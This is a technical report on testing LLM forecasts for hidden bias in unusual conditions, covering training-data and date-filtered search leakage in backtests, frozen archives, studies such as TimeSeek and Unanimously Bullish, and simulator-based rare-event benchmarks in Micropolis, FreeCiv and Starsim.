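### Separating bias from an unforeseeable shock

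If a bank fails without warning, even an excellent forecaster will make large errors in the same direction. A market price or human forecast for the same question, made at the same time, helps to show how much of the error was avoidable. Let q be the market's probability. Then

y − p = (y − q) + (q − p).

The model's error is the market's error plus the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose that on 40 turmoil questions the model's average forecast is 20% and the market's is 30%, and a surprise bank failure causes 60% of the events to happen. The model's mean error is +0.40 and the market's is +0.30, so the gap between the forecasts accounts for the remaining +0.10.

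The gap between the model's forecast and the market price is calculated without the outcome y, so an evaluator can measure it before any question resolves. If the market is unbiased in turmoil, the average gap equals the model's expected error. The gap is also much less noisy than an error measured against the outcome. An outcome with a 30% chance has a standard deviation of 0.46, so detecting a bias of 0.10 takes about 165 independent questions. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, it takes about 18.

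The weak point of this comparison is the assumption that market prices are unbiased. With the slope of 1.83 from *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* and an intercept of zero, a price of 30% corresponds to a true chance of about 17.5%. The model's 20% would then be slightly too high, even though it looks 10 points too low against the market price. The evaluator should therefore run the regime regression on the market prices as well. That regression uses outcomes, so it needs as many unusual cases as any other outcome-based test.

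Prices can also be noisy when few people are trading, as *Foresight Arena* notes. If the model sees the price before it answers, it may copy that price, which would shrink the gap between the price and its forecast.

### Why past crises are poor test material

An evaluator short of unusual cases can't safely add the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic of 2020, because a current LLM's training data include the outcomes of both. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this *parametric leakage* and distinguish it from leakage through the evidence supplied for a forecast.

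Researchers often tell a model to ignore everything after a given date. Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether this works with three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. In each prompt, they gave the latest figures for the US interest rate, inflation and growth, and asked for a forecast of one of the three a year ahead. In their first test, they gave the real date in one prompt, such as 15 May 2005, and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures supplied. In another prompt, they kept the same figures and cut-off but changed the date to 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction and did not react to the date itself would give the same range of answers to both prompts.

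They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 answers to each prompt. All three models failed for all three variables, even after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates. The differences were especially large around the 2007–09 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models made lower forecasts for the real date because they usually treated the figures as the start of a recession. From 2010 to 2012, the models almost always forecast an interest rate near zero when given the real date, and often a higher one when given 2030 as the date.

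A model can fail this test without knowing the outcome. For example, a forecast dated November 2008 would break the three-year rule if the model used its knowledge of 2006 to 2008, which a real forecaster would also have had. Eliseev and Seleznev's second test moves the cut-off to the forecast date. All the models failed again, though this could also reflect knowledge of the period before the forecast. Individual answers give clearer evidence. In an inflation forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 Instruct referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

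The models might also be reacting to the date itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the fictional date as far as 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually much less than they did between the real and fictional dates. Eliseev and Seleznev tested only models that answer without extended reasoning, and they used only one strict form of prompt.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Brier scores of nine models, including three trained for extended reasoning, on 201 event questions that resolved before every model's knowledge cut-off and 276 that resolved after it. Telling the models to ignore everything after 1 January 2023 removed only 48% of the difference between the two sets. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because political and geopolitical events receive more coverage.

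The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. The two scored about the same on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because the reasoning models' explanations kept to the cut-off 98.8% of the time, yet these models had larger remaining differences than the others.

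This kind of leakage harms a test of hidden bias more than a general improvement in scores would. Suppose a model would forecast growth 2 points too high in a crisis, but its memory of past crises removes most of that error. The backtest would then show little or no bias in crises, and users would discover the bias only during the next crisis.

### Leaks through web search

A model trained before an event can still find the answer online. Evaluators commonly restrict search results by date to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the filters were unreliable in searches for evidence on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with the cut-off set to the day each question opened.

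| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

An LLM rated the pages. It agreed exactly with human ratings 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

Web pages can leak later information past a date filter in several ways. For a question about North Korean missile tests, a filter set to 2021 returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a sidebar reporting a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Pages can also leak information by omission. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

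El Lahib and colleagues then gave an LLM different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only strongly leaking pages. Leakage would probably improve the score less in an ordinary backtest, because they chose questions with at least one page that gave away the answer and removed the harmless pages. About 46% of pages contained information from after the cut-off when the cut-off was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, so backtests on older crises are likely to be the most contaminated.

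### What frozen evidence can repair

A *frozen archive* contains only documents captured at the time, so it excludes later edits. Hindcast uses 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each resolved market, the model can read only what people had posted before a chosen moment, and the evaluator compares its forecast with the market price at that moment. *FutureSim* (2026) replays news articles in date order over 88 days and blocks web search. Frozen archives also let an evaluator give old and new model versions the same evidence.

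Even with an archive, a model can still use what it remembers from training. Hindcast and FutureSim avoid this by testing models on events from after their training, which rules out 2008 and 2020 for any current model. An evaluator could instead train a model only on text from before a crisis. Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models exist, but they are orders of magnitude smaller than current LLMs, so their biases may differ.

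The choice of questions can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues point out that people who write questions for a past date know what happened next. A question dated November 2019 about whether schools will close worldwide would itself be a clue.

Hindcast's method of selecting markets can distort a test for bias. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which an LLM that knew the outcome found strong evidence in the archive. This probably removed many surprises, which are the cases an evaluator of unusual conditions most needs. The researchers then balanced the outcomes, ending with 106 "yes" and 110 "no", although 83% of the resolved markets in the original pool were "no". If 83% of the markets with strong evidence were also "no", the balancing alone would raise a calibrated forecaster's intercept a from 0 to about 1.6. The regime coefficients c and d would stay at zero as long as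 the sampling rates for "yes" and "no" did not depend on the regime.

A frozen archive also limits the model to what somebody collected. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to avoid this by combining an archive with a live web search limited to pages published before the forecast date. This gives the agent more evidence, but the search needs safeguards against the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found.

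### What published studies have tested

No published study appears to have run the full test on LLM forecasts, which requires signed errors, regimes fixed in advance and standard errors that allow for shared shocks. Xu and colleagues' survey lists calibration under changed conditions as a task for future research. The regime audit by Chagas and colleagues covered specialised volatility models, not LLMs that answer questions about events.

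Researchers have run rationality tests on LLMs, but without separating unusual conditions from normal ones. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a model 40 past values of a simulated series, asked for the next two, and regressed the errors on the model's latest revision. The coefficient was negative for all six levels of persistence in the series, meaning that the model's forecasts tended to be too high after it had raised them. In a similar experiment, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that large models' forecasts were mostly rational, while smaller models had human-like biases. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested whether one forecast error predicts the next in an experimental market, and found this pattern most clearly in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. These tests show that the regressions work on LLMs, but they provide little evidence about behaviour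 in a crisis.

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) sorted LLM forecasts by the market price, which was known beforehand. They asked ten LLMs about 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 30% better than the market's when the price was between 40% and 60%, but 69% worse when it was below 10% or above 90%. All ten models did worse than the market on these near-certain questions.

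This measures skill relative to the market, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Percentages also exaggerate the contrast. If the market price is right and the model is 10 points off, its expected score is 4% worse at a price of 50% but 21% worse at 95%. The study gives no confidence intervals, and its date-filtered search could have leaked later news. Such leaks would be most helpful soon after a market opened, when the models did best. However, GPT-5.2 beat the market at that stage even without search.

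*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest study to a regime test. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily buy or sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. They made the calls live, so they could not have memorised the outcomes. Zhang labelled each day "after a fall" if the Nasdaq-100 share index had fallen over roughly the previous month, and "calm" otherwise. A call was right if the share price moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next 20 trading days.

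When all three models made a forecast for the same stock, all three forecasts were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. The models were almost perfectly correlated in whether they were right (0.96), largely because they made the same forecasts. Together they were equivalent to about 1.03 independent forecasters.

Zhang calls this a shared bullish bias, and the models' calls barely changed after the fall. But a "buy" call doesn't include a probability. If a share has a 55% chance of rising, "buy" is the better call every time. When the models all said "buy", the share rose more often than shares did in general, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 after a fall. Zhang also left out "hold" answers, so if a model became more cautious and switched from "buy" to "hold", its answer would not have been counted.

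The sample contains only one large sell-off, a 19.7% fall in the index in October and November 2026. Calls from roughly the last four weeks had no 20-day result yet, so they do not count towards accuracy. Asking each model for the probability that the share would rise, rather than for a call, would have provided the data for the logistic regression.

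## Can simulated worlds supply the missing rare cases?

LLMs already forecast events so rare that nobody can check the forecasts by waiting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several LLMs estimate the chances of catastrophic events. The paper cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030. If that figure is right and a model estimated 1.5%, the outcome in 2030 would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

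An evaluator can run the same situation many times in a simulator and count how often a rare event happens. Lee and colleagues built ForecastBench-Sim around this idea, using three simulators. Micropolis is the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, FreeCiv is a strategy game modelled on Civilization, and Starsim simulates a disease spreading from person to person.

### How replays give a true probability

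The benchmark works as follows:

1. The simulator runs a world, such as one city, up to a chosen moment and saves its complete state.
2. A program writes a report on the world's current condition and its history.
3. The model reads the report and answers questions about the world's future.
4. The simulator continues from the saved state 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time.
5. The share of these replays in which an event happens is the estimate of its true probability, q.

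The Micropolis questions cover 15 cities that develop without a player, each paused at game years 20 and 30. At each pause, Lee and colleagues ask 25 yes-or-no questions for each of four horizons, from three to ten game years, which makes 3,000 questions. For example, they ask whether a nuclear meltdown will occur and whether there will be two or more tornadoes. The tail questions are the 940 for which q is above zero but no more than 5%.

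With only one continuation from each saved state, the 940 tail questions would have produced about 14 events, because their mean q is 1.5%. With 1,000 replays per state, a q of 1.5% has a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points, so a single question is enough to show that a 5% forecast was too high for that state. An evaluator with one outcome per question needs about 230 questions to detect an error of that size. In the June 2026 version of the benchmark, Lee and colleagues still settled each question with a single continuation and suggested replays as a later improvement.

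Replays would also make it easier to find a bias confined to one regime. Suppose events in the regime have a true probability, q, of about 20%, forecasts are 5 points too low on average, and the gap between q and the forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points across worlds. An evaluator who sees one outcome per world needs about 530 worlds to detect the bias with 80% power, while one who knows q for each world needs 32.

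More replays remove the luck in the outcomes, but they can't replace more worlds, because all questions about one city still depend on the same saved state. The benchmark has only 15 cities, eight strategy games and four epidemics. Extremely rare events also need more replays, because an event that never happens in 1,000 replays could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%.

### Excess scores

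Even a forecaster who reports q exactly has an expected Brier score above zero, because the outcome still varies. For a forecast f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for every forecaster. Subtracting it leaves the *excess Brier score*, (f − q)². For tail questions, Lee and colleagues use *excess bits*, which come from a logarithmic score in the same way:

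q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

Both are zero when f = q, and lower is better. As noted earlier, forecasting 5% for an event with a true probability of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. The excess in bits is

0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.95) = −0.023 + 0.059 = 0.036.

A forecast of 49% for an event with a true probability of 45% has the same excess Brier score but an excess of only 0.005 bits. Excess bits therefore penalize a fivefold error on a rare event much more heavily than a small error near 50%.

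### Results on rare events

Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, mostly at each model's lowest reasoning setting. They compared the models with a *base rate*, the average q for the same type of question at the same horizon in the other worlds.

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Mean true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Mean forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
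| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 | 0 |

Every model's average forecast was too high in both games. The constant 5% forecast is an unfair baseline, because whoever chose it knew that no tail question had a probability above 5%.

In Micropolis, more capable models overestimated less. The rank correlation between a model's mean forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.68. By contrast, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper, states in its subtitle that more capable models forecast worse "when it matters most".

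### Why selecting by true probability can mislead

Selecting questions by q, before drawing any outcome, avoids the forecaster's dilemma if the forecaster could have worked out q. The models here could not always do so, because they see only a report and the replays start from the simulator's complete saved state.

Suppose two cities have identical reports but differ in something the reports omit, such as the layout of their power lines. The chance of a blackout is 2% in one and 18% in the other. A forecaster that cannot tell them apart should forecast 10% for both.

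| City | True probability | Best forecast from the report | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | −8 points |
| B | 18% | 10% | +8 points |

The forecaster is unbiased because its errors average zero. But an evaluator who keeps only questions with q of at most 5% sees only city A and concludes that the forecast was 8 points too high. The same false appearance of bias arises in a large collection of worlds whenever some questions with low q have reports that resemble those of questions with higher q.

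Psychologists have met a similar problem with human judgments. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, note that studies analysing people's judgments as a function of the objective probability have generally found those judgments too cautious.

Lee and colleagues recognise that it may be impossible to achieve a perfect excess score from the report alone, and that selecting on q can penalise good forecasts. An earlier version of their epidemic results came closer to the probability given the report, because it pooled simulated epidemics with similar case counts on day 20. They later replaced this pooling with replays from a single saved state for each epidemic.

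### How much of the overestimate is real?

The Micropolis results allow a rough check of whether missing information could explain high forecasts on the tail questions. The mean true probability across all 3,000 questions was about 18%, including the 826 events that never happened in any replay. A forecaster who ignored the reports and always said 18% would be unbiased overall but look more than 16 points too high on the tail questions. A forecaster who recognised all 826 of those events and gave the average of the remaining questions for everything else would say about 25%. The highest model average on tail questions was 30%, which is hard to attribute to missing information because it exceeds both figures, but missing information alone could easily produce an average of 5%.

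The FreeCiv tail result is weak evidence of bias, because selecting the questions can make even an unbiased forecast overshoot. The base rate is roughly unbiased over the whole pool of candidate questions, but on the tail questions it averaged 17%, compared with 21% for the models and a mean q of 2%. It therefore overshot by about four fifths as much as the models did.

The link with capability is also ambiguous, because more capable models may be less biased but may also get more information out of the report. A forecaster who can tell city A from city B doesn't have to say 10% for both, so selecting by q makes that forecaster look less biased.

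Changes to the prompt give better evidence, because they leave the questions and the report the same. Lee and colleagues asked eight models about five cities, varying the number of questions in each prompt. Tail forecasts were too high by an average of 15 points with one question per prompt, 10 points with four, and 7 points with 50, the number used in the main results. Missing information cannot explain the difference, since the best forecast from a given report does not depend on how many questions the prompt contains. Because the highest and lowest averages differ by 8 points, the forecasts in at least one of these formats must differ from the best forecasts by about 4 points or more on average.

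Some of this may come from the sample answers in the prompt, 0.65 and 0.03. With one question per prompt, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of the questions. Leaving out all answers of 0.65 reduced the average tail loss with one question per prompt from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, which was still about twice the loss with 50 questions per prompt.

Putting more questions in a prompt did not simply make models better at rare events. In FreeCiv, the change from one question per prompt to groups of up to 50 reduced the tail loss from 0.556 to 0.332 bits but worsened scores on questions with q between 5% and 95%. On 231 of those mid-range questions, the mean forecast fell from 42% to 33%, although the mean true probability was 49%. The models seem to have given lower probabilities to everything, which helps on tail questions and hurts elsewhere. (The two runs took place on different days and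 used different hosts for two of the models, so grouping may not be the only cause.)

Models that ranked higher on the FreeCiv tail questions tended to rank lower on the mid-range ones, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two rankings. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, ranked first of 24 models on the tail questions and 22nd on the mid-range ones. Scoring only questions about rare events rewards a forecaster who always expects nothing to happen, just as scoring only disasters rewards one who always predicts disaster.

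Ignorance of the game's rules does not clearly explain the tail errors either. Lee and colleagues gave the models 206 statements about the Micropolis engine to mark as true, false or unknown. After adjusting for general capability, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.59 with forecasting performance on mid-range events, but only 0.12 on tail events. With only 24 models, a moderate relationship for tail events cannot be ruled out.

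A cleaner test would select questions by type instead of by q. An evaluator could compare the mean forecast with the mean q across all the meltdown questions. Both cities in the example would then count, and their errors would cancel. Lee and colleagues have released the forecasts and true probabilities, so anyone can run this test.

### Quantiles that are too low

The numerical questions largely avoid the problem, because Lee and colleagues did not select them for unusually low or high outcomes. In FreeCiv, models gave five quantiles for quantities such as the number of cities a civilization will have. A forecaster with less information should give wider ranges, but outcomes should still exceed its 75% quantile at most 25% of the time.

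At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the forecast 55.8% of the time, averaged across the 24 models. Lee and colleagues resampled the eight games and got a 95% interval of 49.5% to 60.8%. At the four shorter horizons, the rates ranged from 58.9% to 69.1%. These results are much stronger evidence of a real bias than the tail questions provide.

The likely reason is that the models underestimated how strongly most quantities grow after turn 60, when the reports end. A simple baseline that added the changes seen in the other games to the current value had an excess score of 0.070, against 0.402 for the best model. The models had not seen those games, so the gap reflects growth they failed to anticipate, not a failure to use the report.

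This bias affects ordinary games and shows up in the average over all of them, so it is not hidden in the way the bias in this report's opening example is. Its direction also varies by quantity. Outcomes exceeded the 75% quantile too often for eight of the nine types of question, but for the number of wonders (special buildings) in the world they did so only 8.2% of the time. Lee and colleagues also cited a result from the companion paper showing that forecasts of a civilization's treasury were too high at the longest horizons, where about half of the outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantile.

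### The measles record

Lee and colleagues looked for the same fault in real data. They gave 28 models counts of reported measles cases in US states, from seasons that began between 1928 and 1962, without telling them what the numbers measured. In forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantile 82.3% of the time. Every model's rate was above the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts.

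The case selection weakens this result. It included only outbreaks that became large enough, and it used data from the whole season to place each forecast before the peak. Nobody forecasting at the time could have known whether an outbreak would grow large enough or whether its peak was still to come, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. Suppose the selection had kept the largest 30% of a set of outbreaks that looked alike at forecast time. Outcomes would exceed a correct 75% quantile in 25% of the full set. All of those outbreaks would be among the 30% kept, so the rate in the selected cases would be 25/30, or 83%. The actual effect depends on how many similar-looking seasons were left out.

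The models may have seen the measles record during training, but memory is an unlikely cause of this bias. A model that remembered a large outbreak would have forecast more cases, which would have hidden some of the bias. The forecasts looked even worse when Lee and colleagues told the models what the numbers represented. Outcomes then exceeded the 75% quantile 91.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the same series without labels.

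The researchers found the fault while exploring the data. They first hypothesized that the lower quantiles would be too high, but the results did not support this. The match between FreeCiv and measles is therefore a reason to test for the fault in forecasts of new outbreaks, with starting dates chosen from information available at the time.

### Epidemics that follow a known equation

In the Starsim questions, the report contains nearly everything a good forecaster needs. It describes 5,000 people who each have about six contacts a day and stay infectious for an average of ten days if infected. It also gives the chance of transmission per contact.

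Lee and colleagues used these figures in a standard epidemic equation. In one of the four worlds, the chance of transmission is 3% per contact. On day 20, 327 people are infectious and 4,569 have never been infected. The equation gives

6 × 0.03 × 327 × 4,569/5,000 ≈ 54

new infections a day, while about 327/10 ≈ 33 people recover. Following these rates forward gives a forecast for day 40 or day 60.

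This forecast was within 12% of the true median in every case. It was a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, yet only seven of the 24 models scored better. Missing information therefore cannot explain the poor scores of the other 17. But the comparison measures overall skill, so it doesn't show whether those models tended to forecast too many infections or too few.

### Conditional questions

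Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A conditional question asks how likely an event is if something else happens. Only one history takes place in the real world, so evaluators usually cannot find out what would have happened otherwise.

Lee and colleagues restarted each Starsim epidemic from day 20 with a vaccination campaign for 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 did better than if they had reused their own no-vaccine forecasts. More capable models again tended to score better.

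In FreeCiv, the models first gave the probability of an event, then learned one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that two civilizations had gone to war, and answered again. The true probability given that fact is the event's frequency among the replays in which the fact held. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they changed their forecasts by 18 points on average, while the true probability changed by only 7. Overall, the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the first ones.

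The models were reacting to the facts, because asking again without any news moved their forecasts by less than 3 points. They did worst when the fact concerned the quantity they were forecasting, such as when they learned that a civilization had lost at least three cities and then had to predict how many it would have later. On these questions, updating worsened the excess Brier score by 0.053.

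This matters for hidden bias because a forecaster that misjudges the effect of dramatic news will make its largest mistakes during turmoil. The errors in FreeCiv had no consistent direction across all kinds of question. But 90 of the 400 questions included news that a war had started, so an evaluator could check whether forecasts err in one direction after that news.

Interventions also let an evaluator create unusual conditions on purpose. A program could copy a saved city, add an earthquake to one copy, and write a report on each. If the forecaster's mean error differed between the two versions across many cities, the difference would be due to either the earthquake or chance. In real records, the effect of a crisis is mixed with the effects of everything else that changed at the time.

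### Do the results carry over to real events?

Models that do well in the simulations also tend to do well on some real-world leaderboards. Lee and colleagues combined all their scores into one ranking and compared it with three others.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Rank correlation | After adjusting for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
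| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The 95% intervals for all three adjusted correlations include zero. The agreement may therefore mean only that more capable models do better at most things. Even a perfect correlation would be of little use for detecting bias, because a ranking doesn't show the direction of a model's errors. The same model could rank first on two benchmarks while overestimating rare events in one and underestimating them in the other.

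The simulators are also much simpler than the world. Programmers chose how often disasters strike in Micropolis, and someone who has played such games might reasonably expect more disasters than a real city has. A model that overestimates tornadoes in Micropolis may be applying its knowledge of games, which it would not use to make forecasts about a real dam or bank. Lee and colleagues add that FreeCiv's civilizations follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to human opponents who adapt.

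All the tail questions concern rare outcomes, and most of the worlds were not in an unusual state when the forecasts began. The published results are therefore better evidence about calibration on rare events than about bias in unusual conditions. To study that bias, an evaluator could choose worlds by a condition stated in the report, such as a recent disaster or an ongoing war, and regress q − f on it.
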